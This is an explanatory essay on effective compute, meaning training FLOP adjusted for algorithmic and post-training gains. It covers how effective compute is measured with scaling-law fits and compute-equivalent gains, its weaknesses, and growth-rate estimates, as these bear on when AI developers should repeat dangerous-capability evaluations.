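# Effective compute growth and when to repeat dangerous-capability evaluations

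## What effective compute is and why evaluation schedules refer to it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, or by copying itself and gathering resources without human help. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests and use the results to help decide how closely to guard a model and whether to release it. They typically test before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by an AI safety non-profit.

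Each evaluation result applies to one model on one date. The developer then trains the model further, fine-tunes it, connects it to tools and finds better ways to prompt it, and soon there is a successor. Continuous testing is hardly practical because thorough tests are slow. A model may refuse a dangerous request that it is able to fulfil, so testers often have to fine-tune it to see what it can do. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the safety policy of Claude's developer Anthropic, gives fine-tuning as the reason serious evaluations "may be very time consuming". Under the 2025 version, a full round of testing, including the resulting decision, should ideally take no more than about a month.

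Someone therefore has to decide when the last result is out of date. If they wait too long, a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before anyone tests it. If they test too soon, they spend weeks on a model that has barely changed. Some developers repeat the tests once a quantity they call effective compute has grown by a fixed factor, such as four.

### Training compute and scaling laws

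Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled; the car's speed would then correspond to a chip's operations per second. One Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take roughly a thousand of these chips running at full speed for a year (own arithmetic).

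Training compute grows because chips perform more operations per dollar and developers spend more money. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations per dollar on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Cheaper hardware lets more companies afford a run of a given size, but it does not change what a run of that size produces. Both causes increase the FLOP count, so an evaluation schedule does not need to separate them.

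Why would anyone judge a model's abilities by counting operations? The answer lies in scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its average error in doing so is its log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. When developers increase compute, and increase the model's size and its training data along with it, the loss falls along a smooth curve that is close to a power law:

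L(C) = L∞ + k · C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, L∞ is the irreducible loss (the error that no amount of compute would remove), and k and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. For instance, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) subtracts an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fits a power law to the remainder.

Schedules are stated in multiples of compute because, on this curve, equal multiples shrink the removable part of the loss by equal proportions. Quadrupling C multiplies that part by 4^(−b), whether the starting point is 10²⁰ or 10²⁵ FLOP. If b were 0.1, each quadrupling would remove about 13 per cent of it (own arithmetic, with an illustrative exponent). A rule that required new tests after every additional 10²⁵ FLOP would trigger them rarely while models were small and almost constantly once they were large.

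Compute also has practical advantages, which Heim and Koessler set out at length. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when no test score is available. The calculation takes little work, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model.

But the smooth curve describes loss, and a low loss is not dangerous in itself. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is tight, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. The loose link between loss and capabilities makes evaluations hard to schedule, because a capability may improve suddenly while loss falls smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and a later one, at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, did far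 better than chance. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying ability grows gradually. They may well be right, but an attacker who needs a working procedure also either gets one or doesn't, so a useful degree of help could still appear between one test and the next.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

The curve holds for one method of training, and methods improve. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that reduces the training compute needed for a given performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes it from the falling price of compute, which lowers the cost of each operation but not the number of operations needed.

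*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the least compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. Someone who looked only at the FLOP count would have thought the 2019 network was much weaker than AlexNet, although it was just as accurate. Developers seldom use such gains to reduce compute. They usually keep compute the same or increase it to get a better model, and if compute stays the same, the FLOP count doesn't reflect the improvement.

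A second gap comes from post-training enhancements, the gains that developers make after pretraining, the long initial run on large amounts of data. They make these gains through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers), tools, longer reasoning, or scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps). Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5x to 20x increase in training compute would. By their 2024 figures, fine-tuning usually used about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. A model's abilities could therefore improve greatly with little increase in its total training compute.

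### Effective compute

Effective compute is meant to account for improvements in training methods. It is the training compute that a fixed older method would have needed to match a new model's performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* describes a thought experiment in which the models of 2012 are scaled up with more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that", until they match the models of 2018. On a scaling curve, effective compute is the amount of compute at which the old method reaches the new model's loss.

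Written as a product, with everything measured against a chosen reference model:

E = C × A × P

C is the model's physical training compute divided by the reference model's. A is the algorithmic multiplier, or how many times more compute the reference method would need to get the same result. P is the corresponding multiplier for post-training enhancements. All three equal 1 for the reference model.

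Suppose a developer trains a new model with 3 times the FLOP of the last one it tested, uses methods that are twice as efficient, and leaves post-training unchanged. Then E = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 (own arithmetic). A rule that requires new tests at 4x effective compute would apply, although the 3x increase in FLOP alone would not have triggered it. Effective compute can also grow without a larger training run. If C is unchanged and A and P are both 2, effective compute rises fourfold.

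Growth rates combine by the same multiplication. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every year, effective compute doubles every 12 months even without additional hardware, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase, a figure it labels speculative. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic multiplied annual growth factors of 4.2 for compute, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for post-training to get roughly 35x a year, though the post-training factor is an informal estimate.

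Not all definitions of effective compute include all three factors. In 2023 Anthropic defined it as the compute that training would have required without improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. The 2025 version measures only the pretrained model and counts post-training gains in months, because it has no metric for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates what it calls "effective scaleup" with two factors, 3x for compute and 3x for algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to 9x. The meaning of "4x effective compute" therefore depends on whether it includes P.

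The identity is also an approximation, because the factors interact. Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much compute each had saved. The separate savings multiplied to 21.7x over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the combined saving was only 7.9x when they measured it directly. Multiplying published gains is therefore likely to overestimate A, and a schedule based on that estimate would trigger tests too early.

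A also varies with C and with the reference method. In the same team's scaling experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9x at one level of loss and 29x at a lower level, which is harder to reach. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, so their figures for large models are extrapolations. I would still take the dependence seriously, because it affects what effective compute means as well as how precisely it can be measured.

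Effective compute depends on how performance is measured, and Heim and Koessler observe that it tracks risk only as well as the chosen metric does. Test loss is smooth and easy to measure, but it is no more closely related to actual harm than the FLOP count is. Benchmarks of practical ability are more closely related, but their scores can jump, and a developer can game them. For reasons like these, Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. They consider it best suited to internal use by companies, whose staff have the data to calculate it. This partly explains why the EU's law counts plain operations while company test schedules refer to effective compute.

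### Triggers, buffers and caps

Under a compute trigger, a developer repeats the evaluations once effective compute has grown by a fixed factor since the last round. Evaluations therefore happen more often when effective compute grows faster, but their timing is only as accurate as the developer's measurement of it.

A calendar trigger repeats evaluations after a fixed time, such as three or six months. It needs no measurement and catches gains that nobody has quantified. Its weakness is that the amount of progress in six months can vary widely.

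Under a capability trigger, the developer runs a quick test often, and runs the full evaluations when the score changes by a set amount. This works only if the score changes when the dangerous ability does. A capability trigger determines when to test, so it differs from a capability threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats as the level of ability at which a developer may need additional safety measures.

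Whichever trigger a developer picks, the model keeps improving between tests. A safety buffer is the margin between the alarm threshold and dangerous capability, and it must be large enough to cover that improvement. Anthropic's 2023 policy combined a test at every 4x increase in effective compute with a 6x buffer. Under this policy, if the alarm threshold is at an effective compute of 1, dangerous capability is at 6. A model tested just below 1 passes, and its next test comes just below 4, where it sets off the alarm. That leaves a factor of about 1.5 for training that continues during the test (own arithmetic). The scheme assumes that capability rises with effective compute without sudden jumps. Anthropic has since dropped the fixed 6x buffer.

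Limits on scaling itself come in two forms. A rate cap limits how fast effective compute or another measure of scale may grow, for example to threefold per year, so it slows developers without stopping them. A level cap limits a model's absolute scale or performance until a stated condition is met, such as adequate security against theft. Anthropic set itself a level cap in 2023 when it committed to pause training until it had the necessary safeguards.

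A rate cap could make the compute trigger redundant. If effective compute may grow no more than fourfold in any twelve months, a 4x trigger can fire about once a year at most (own arithmetic). Yearly tests would happen at least as often, and scheduling them would not require measuring effective compute. Whether a fixed multiple still adds anything to the schedule depends on which of the three factors the cap limits, since a cap on C alone leaves A and P free to grow, and on how far developers comply with it.

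## Measuring the effective compute gap between two models

A developer that has promised new tests at 4x effective compute must work out the effective compute gap between each new model and the last one it tested. A FLOP count captures only part of that gap. To account for the rest, the developer can measure the new model's loss and use the scaling curve of an older method to estimate how much compute that method would have needed to reach the same loss.

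### From two losses to a multiple

1. Choose a baseline method and freeze it. The baseline includes the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters), the training data, and the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text.
2. Choose a test set, a body of text that none of the models saw in training. Every model must split it into tokens in the same way.
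3. Train baseline models of several sizes and fit L(C) = L∞ + k · C^(−b) to their losses. The irreducible loss, L∞, acts as a floor.
4. Measure the new model's loss L on the same test set and solve for C. The answer, (k / (L − L∞))^(1/b), is the new model's effective compute.
5. Divide it by the effective compute of the last model that went through full evaluations.

The constant k cancels in the division, which leaves

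E_new / E_old = ((L_old − L∞) / (L_new − L∞))^(1/b)

Suppose the floor is 1.70, the last tested model had a loss of 2.20, and the new one has a loss of 2.18. The loss above the floor has fallen from 0.50 to 0.48. With an exponent b of 0.05, 1/b is 20, so the new model has (0.50/0.48)^20, or about 2.3, times the effective compute of the old one. This is below a 4x trigger for repeating the evaluations. A 4x gap would require the loss above the floor to fall by about 6.7 per cent, to roughly 0.467, which is a drop of only 1.5 per cent in the total loss (own arithmetic).

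Raising a ratio to the twentieth power magnifies small errors in it. The table shows the different multiples that the same two measured losses give when the floor or the exponent changes (own calculations).

| Assumption | Loss above the floor | Exponent | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.50 to 0.48 | 0.05 | 2.3x |
| Floor 0.1 higher | 0.40 to 0.38 | 0.05 | 2.8x |
| Lower exponent | 0.50 to 0.48 | 0.04 | 2.8x |
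| Both changes | 0.40 to 0.38 | 0.04 | 3.6x |
| Higher exponent | 0.50 to 0.48 | 0.093 | 1.6x |

Errors of this size are realistic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted the exponent of 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* without a floor, because they saw no sign that their models were approaching one. Fits that include a floor tend to give steeper curves. Gundlach and colleagues obtained 0.093 for their Transformers and cite 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study of the model Chinchilla, which used different data and a different tokeniser. A developer therefore has to fit its own exponent on its own test set.

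Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the loss floor at 1.69, and a later team that reanalysed their data got 1.8, so estimates from the same data can differ by about 0.1.

The table overstates the effect of changing the floor, because refitting the curve also changes the exponent, and near the baseline models the two changes almost cancel. Raising the floor by 0.1 would raise the exponent from 0.05 to about 0.063 and return the multiple to 2.3x (own arithmetic). The choice of floor matters more when the new model's loss is far below any baseline model's, because curves that agree over the fitted range diverge beyond it. This is usually the case, since few developers would pay for a frontier-sized run with an outdated method just to extend a curve.

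Noise is harder to remove. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the random starting point of training. This variation is as large as the entire fall in loss in the worked example. Larger runs may vary less than theirs, which used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but a developer that trains its largest model only once cannot average the variation away.

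Counting conventions also affect the result. Step 2 requires identical tokens because Kaplan and colleagues expect a change of vocabulary to rescale the whole loss. They also left out the embedding layers, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, when they counted parameters and compute. The Chinchilla study included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. The difference is slight in a very large model, but the embedding table accounts for nearly all of the 1.6 million parameters in the smallest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained (own arithmetic). The counting rule can therefore change the slope of a curve fitted to small models.

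### Larsen's case against effective FLOP

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast, objects to effective compute as a unit. He argues that nobody can apply the multiplier for better algorithms without first settling several questions, and that most people who use it haven't settled them. He grants that compute is a natural measure when scaling produces so many new capabilities, and that adjusting it for better algorithms is tempting.

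The size of the gap depends on the benchmark used to measure it. Many people use perplexity, which is the loss expressed on another scale. But scaffolding a model or asking it to reason step by step improves its performance on practical tasks without changing its perplexity. Such a change might therefore add a lot of effective compute as measured by a reasoning test, but none as measured by perplexity.

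The measured gap can also depend on scale. Larsen argues that the loss curves of the LSTM and the Transformer are not parallel on a logarithmic plot, so the factor of compute that the Transformer saves varies with size, and no single number describes the improvement. In his extreme case, the LSTM's curve goes flat on the chosen benchmark. Switching to Transformers could then count as a millionfold gain in effective compute even if the actual difference in capability was small.

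The formula above shows how this could happen. Suppose the loss of LSTMs levels off at some value, the last model's loss was 0.10 above that level, and a Transformer's loss is 0.05 above it. With an exponent of 0.05, this 0.05 fall in loss gives a multiple of 2^20, or about a million (own arithmetic). If the Transformer's loss were below that level, no amount of LSTM compute would match it and the multiple would be undefined.

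Larsen's evidence is a graph by Kaplan and colleagues, which is weaker support than he suggests because he reads it as a comparison of compute when it plots loss against the number of parameters. The graph does show that LSTMs keep up with Transformers on tokens early in a passage and fall behind on later ones, so it is plausible that the gap changes with scale. Direct measurements against compute came later.

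He adds that the unit will fit future systems even less well. If developers build a model that reasons better than its predecessor but recalls fewer facts, the mix of questions in the test will determine whether a single multiple shows it as more or less advanced.

According to the definition Larsen quotes, Anthropic measured effective compute by tracking how capabilities improve as models scale, and it named cross-entropy loss as an example of what to track. Larsen reads this as fixing the metric, but an example leaves other measures open. The definition does not specify which techniques belong to the baseline or at what scale to compare methods, and it gives no rule for enhancements that make the model much more useful without changing the loss. OpenAI's policy at the time called for evaluations at a 2x increase in effective compute but, Larsen notes, did not define the term.

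He concludes that developers should usually talk about benchmark scores instead. He concedes that developers can game benchmarks more easily than FLOP. But he points out that effective compute is no harder to game than benchmarks, since a developer could make a model do badly on the relevant test and then claim that effective compute had not risen.

A careful policy could address much of this criticism by supplying the missing specifications. Heim and Koessler give the example of "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss", which includes a reference model and a metric. A policy could add the baseline method and the test set. For developers who want a measure closer to practical ability, Heim and Koessler suggest a fixed basket of benchmarks, like the basket of goods economists use.

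The objection about scale is more serious, because the ratio changes with scale and careful wording cannot make it constant. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension, and that progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it creates new ones, a difference that effective compute does not measure. *GATE* still considers the concept useful enough to apply, and cites its use in planning at major AI companies. This defence is reasonable for a model of the whole economy. It is weaker for a schedule of safety evaluations, because companies' use of a measure is little evidence that it would detect a dangerous jump in capabilities.

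### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) provides the comparison missing from Larsen's example. Gundlach and colleagues started from a published estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which changes produced the gain.

Removing improvements from a small Transformer one at a time showed that most had made training less than twice as efficient. For instance, a newer activation function (the simple operation each artificial neuron applies to its input) made training 1.17 times as efficient, and different schedules for the learning rate made less than 5 per cent difference. That left most of the 22,000x unexplained.

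The team then trained three families of models over a range of sizes: a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM. All used the same text and tokeniser, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each family. For each family, they fitted a power law to the lowest loss above the floor at each level of compute.

The exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers have nearly parallel curves, so the improvements since 2017 save about the same factor of compute at any size. The LSTM's curve is shallower, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4 (own arithmetic from the exponents). Extrapolating the curves to the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about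 77x.

The other change whose benefit grows with scale is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any increase in compute on size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice, assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla formula is correct. They ran no new experiments for this calculation. The two recommendations are similar at moderate scales and diverge at larger ones.

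At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the study uses as the 2023 level, the pieces combine as follows:

- 352x from the move from the LSTM to a Transformer scaled by the older recipe
- 3.7x from the better split between size and data
- 2.6x from the improvements that save the same factor at every scale

The product of the factors is about 3,360x. Because they multiply, the study calculates each factor's share on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent. (MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, gave 91 per cent in its summary of an earlier version, which extrapolated to the larger runs of 2025.) At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same eleven years of progress may have produced a gain of only about 20x.

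The large figures come from extrapolating experiments at around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs about a hundred thousand times larger. When the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent either way, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP constant, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. They also found little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The 3,360x figure is therefore a rough guide at best. The finding that a few scale-dependent changes dominate is more reliable, since it held throughout the sensitivity analysis.

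Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. They used a constant 2x, taken from earlier literature. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but both studies contradict a constant multiplier. Forethought also cites a paper that found the opposite pattern for filtering training data, which helps small runs but loses its value in large ones.

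The algorithmic multiplier A in E = C × A × P therefore depends on compute, and it can rise without any new invention. Suppose two Transformers are built by the same method, but the second uses 3 times the compute of the first. Measured against a Transformer baseline, the gap is 3x, which is too small to set off a 4x trigger for new tests. Measured against an LSTM baseline, the gap is 3 raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 4.6x, which is enough. With the LSTM baseline, a "4x" rule would require new tests after only a 2.7x increase in physical compute (own arithmetic). Both gaps are correct measurements of effective compute, and a policy that does not name its baseline allows either one.

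The same dependence on scale can delay tests. Developers commonly try a new method on small models first, where an improvement that grows with scale may look modest. If they then multiply the FLOP of the large run by the saving measured on small models, they will underestimate the new model's effective compute. Measuring the loss of the full-sized model, as in step 4, avoids this mistake because it includes the improvement at full scale.

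Much of the measured progress would have disappeared if compute had been held constant. Using the study's earlier figures, Forethought puts the gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400x when compute grows as it actually did, and at 155x when runs stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP. An estimate of A from a period of rapid scaling therefore includes some of the effect of C, and applying it to a period of slower scaling will overestimate algorithmic progress.

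The developer can limit this problem by using the method behind the last evaluated model as the baseline and replacing it after each round. It probably already has small runs of that method from planning the earlier model. The multiple then measures how much more compute the old method would have needed to produce the new model. This suits an evaluation schedule, which depends on how far a model has advanced since the last evaluation rather than since 2012. Because the baseline changes each round, successive multiples no longer multiply into a reliable long-run total, but that total isn't necessary for deciding when to repeat evaluations.

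### Converting post-training gains into compute

Loss on a test set measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, so it can stay flat while the model becomes far more capable. A search tool or a scaffold can add capabilities without changing the model itself, which leaves the loss the same. Fine-tuning does change the model, but training it to follow instructions or solve problems doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting web pages.

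The standard way to put a number on such gains comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who call it the compute-equivalent gain. It applies the logic of the loss calculation to any benchmark:

1. Train a model with compute C and record its score without the enhancement.
2. Record the score of a model with the same compute and the enhancement.
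3. Estimate the compute C′ that an unenhanced model would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they used scores from published papers, which often gave only a lower bound on the gain in effective compute. In one case, a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model, trained as a verifier, chose the best. A 6-billion-parameter model using this method beat a 175-billion-parameter model without it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method's gain was equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 26 times.

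Where published scores allowed it, the researchers estimated the compute gap by interpolation. Verifiers trained to check each step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, raised a maths score by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

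The method makes different kinds of enhancement comparable, but its results are also the best support for Larsen's point about benchmarks. Fine-tuning Google's language model PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 5x on a set of school maths problems and 1,700x on a set of competition problems. Adding a vote among many attempted answers raised the second figure to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. They warn that a huge gain may only mean that extra training compute does little for the score in question, so even a small improvement would take a lot of compute to match.

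Gains also change with model size, as they do in pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, helps large models more than small ones. A gain could be defined as the extra compute an unenhanced model would need to match an enhanced one, or as the compute an enhanced model could save while still matching an unenhanced one, and the two differ when the gain depends on model size. Davidson and colleagues suspect that several enhancements together give a gain much smaller than the product of their separate gains, though they lacked the data to test this.

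AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools and memory, are the most awkward case for safety testing. Without a scaffold, a language model cannot run code or browse the web, so no amount of training compute would raise its score on tasks that require these abilities, and the effective compute gain from adding a scaffold has no meaningful value. Tests of whether a model can copy itself and gather resources involve such tasks. Davidson and colleagues propose comparing one agent design with another instead. For an evaluation schedule, that means including a fixed scaffold in the baseline, alongside the training method.

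Despite these problems, post-training gains are too large to ignore. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was equivalent to 10x more pretraining compute. Even if the true figure is half that, a developer could pass a 4x threshold through this change alone while its pretraining loss did not change.

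The developer could multiply the two results. If the loss calculation gives 2.3x and new post-training methods are worth 2x on a relevant benchmark, the product is 4.6x, which exceeds the 4x threshold (own arithmetic). This is better than leaving P out, but it mixes a gain in predicting text with a gain in, for example, answering biology questions. Giving both finished models the same test and converting the change in score directly into effective compute would be cleaner. The wording of Anthropic's 2025 policy suggests this approach, since it applied the 4x threshold to performance on "automated tests in risk-relevant domains". However, the policy still counted fine-tuning gains separately, in calendar time.

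Using a score like this requires choices that using loss does not. Heim and Koessler note that there is no agreement on when in a model's life cycle to measure it or which prompting techniques to allow. A developer that lets only the new model reason step by step will report a larger gap than one that tests both models the same way. For dangerous-capability evaluations, developers should test each model with the best methods available at the time of its test, because an attacker would use them. The measured gap should then include any gain from better prompting, and developers should record their methods so that others can repeat the comparison.

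### Would raw FLOP be simpler?

A plain operation count looks attractive because it needs no baseline, fitted floor or benchmark. A commenter on Larsen's post asks why regulation and evaluations should not be based on actual FLOP, since the number of operations a training run performed is a fairly simple fact.

The reply in the thread is that a large algorithmic improvement can make one model much more capable than another trained with the same FLOP, and that thresholds should follow risk as closely as possible. This is a strong reply when the thresholds are used to schedule evaluations. The measurement problems make the size of algorithmic improvements uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't justify treating them as zero, as a raw FLOP count does.

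Developers can still use FLOP as a backstop. As long as new methods are no worse than the old ones, effective compute relative to a recent baseline grows at least as fast as physical compute. A developer whose training compute has risen fourfold since the last evaluation can therefore start a new one without fitting a curve, and estimate effective compute only when the increase is smaller.

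## Estimating how fast effective compute grows

The most complete growth estimate in a company safety policy is the 35x a year in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which is the product of 4.2x for compute, 2.8x for algorithms and 3x for post-training. Anthropic needed a figure for average past progress to define one of its capability thresholds, and the factors cover about 2018 to May 2024. The compute and algorithm factors come from studies by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, while the post-training factor is Anthropic's own guess.

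The threshold concerns models that can do AI research well enough to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in scaling. Anthropic would consider it crossed if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or looked set to grow, as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Growth of 35x a year compounds to 1,225x over two years, which the policy rounds to 1,000x.

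Squaring the growth rate also squares any error in it. If post-training had contributed 2x a year instead of 3x, the yearly rate would be 24x and the threshold about 550x. At 4x, the threshold would be about 2,200x. The policy also defines effective compute in terms of the pretrained model alone, which excludes post-training and gives 12x a year and a threshold of about 140x (own arithmetic). A year of 500x growth would therefore count as a dramatic acceleration under the pretrained-only definition, but would fall well short if post-training were included at 3x a year.

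### Physical compute

Newer estimates of the first factor are close to Anthropic's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models, and puts the largest runs at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If that rate held until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times today's compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 4x a year over the past decade, the product of 1.5x more compute per dollar and 2.5x more spending. Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1x, which is the rate for "notable" models, a wider group than the very largest. Over six years, the difference between 4x and 5x a year compounds to a factor of almost four (own arithmetic).

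Individual developers do not follow these averages closely. Each earlier GPT model used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and OpenAI was short of chips. Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that the company had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP could have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments.

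In You's view, a hundredfold larger model every two years is unrealistic because it would require ten times more compute each year. One every three years, or about 5x growth a year, might be feasible.

Longer training runs can also add compute, but only for a while. Leaked data suggest that GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train on about 25,000 chips. Extending a 100-day run to 200 days doubles its compute once, which equals about five months of growth at 5x a year (own arithmetic). A long run also commits the developer to the methods that were current when it began. If software improves threefold in a year, a model that takes an extra year to train is at a threefold disadvantage. Most of the growth must therefore come from more and faster chips.

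Larger quantities of new chips take longer to obtain. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but that a data centre for hundreds of thousands usually takes one to two years, and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. That would reduce average growth in the value of the stock to about 1.5x a year (own arithmetic). Some data centres are finished sooner, such as xAI's Colossus, which took 122 days to build.

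Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips for a time if developers devote a rising share of it to training. Epoch AI thought this could sustain growth of 5x a year for another one or two years. If spending on hardware grows 2.2x a year and each dollar buys 1.5x more computation, the capacity of the stock grows about 3.3x a year. A run that grows 5x a year then needs a share of the chips that rises by about half each year. A developer that starts with half its chips on one run would need all of them in less than two years (own arithmetic), which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. Growth of 4x to 5x a year therefore describes the recent past well but is a doubtful assumption for 2028.

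### Software

Estimates of software progress differ far more. "Software" here covers better algorithms and training data, and some studies also include post-training. Some estimates therefore correspond to the algorithmic multiplier A and others to A × P, so multiplying estimates together can count post-training twice.

The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead places models on a common scale of capability, and its main method gives a sixfold fall a year. As a check, the study also looked directly at models that had matched earlier ones with less compute. This gave a central estimate of 10x, but individual cases ranged from 2x to 400x.

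The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. From the slope of a line through these models, it estimates that the required compute falls by 16x to 60x a year, including post-training. Its overall guess, allowing for the weaknesses of the method, is 20x a year.

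Epoch AI collected the estimates and their error ranges in a review of this literature. The table also includes the review author's best guess and the annual rate the review derives from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

| Estimate | What it measures | Growth a year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2x | None |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
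| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark performance, mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025, including post-training | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x around a guess of 20x |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after some model has first reached it. A developer that is catching up can use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model BERT and used 3 per cent of the original training compute. The smaller model's FLOP count leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, so distillation looks like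 a huge gain in efficiency.

The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. Catch-up rates are therefore useful for judging how soon a dangerous capability might spread to smaller companies, but they probably overstate how fast the frontier moves. A schedule for testing new frontier models should give catch-up rates less weight.

The choice of benchmark also affects the results. Developers can train a model towards popular tests, which raises its scores faster than its general ability. Ho and colleagues avoided this by measuring how well models predict text, but that leaves out most of what post-training adds. Reasoning training arrived during the period that MIRI studied and raised benchmark scores a great deal, partly because the models do more computation each time they answer a question. A count of training compute doesn't include that extra computation.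 The switch to reasoning may also have been a single large step, in which case a line fitted through two years of data would wrongly treat it as growth that continues every year.

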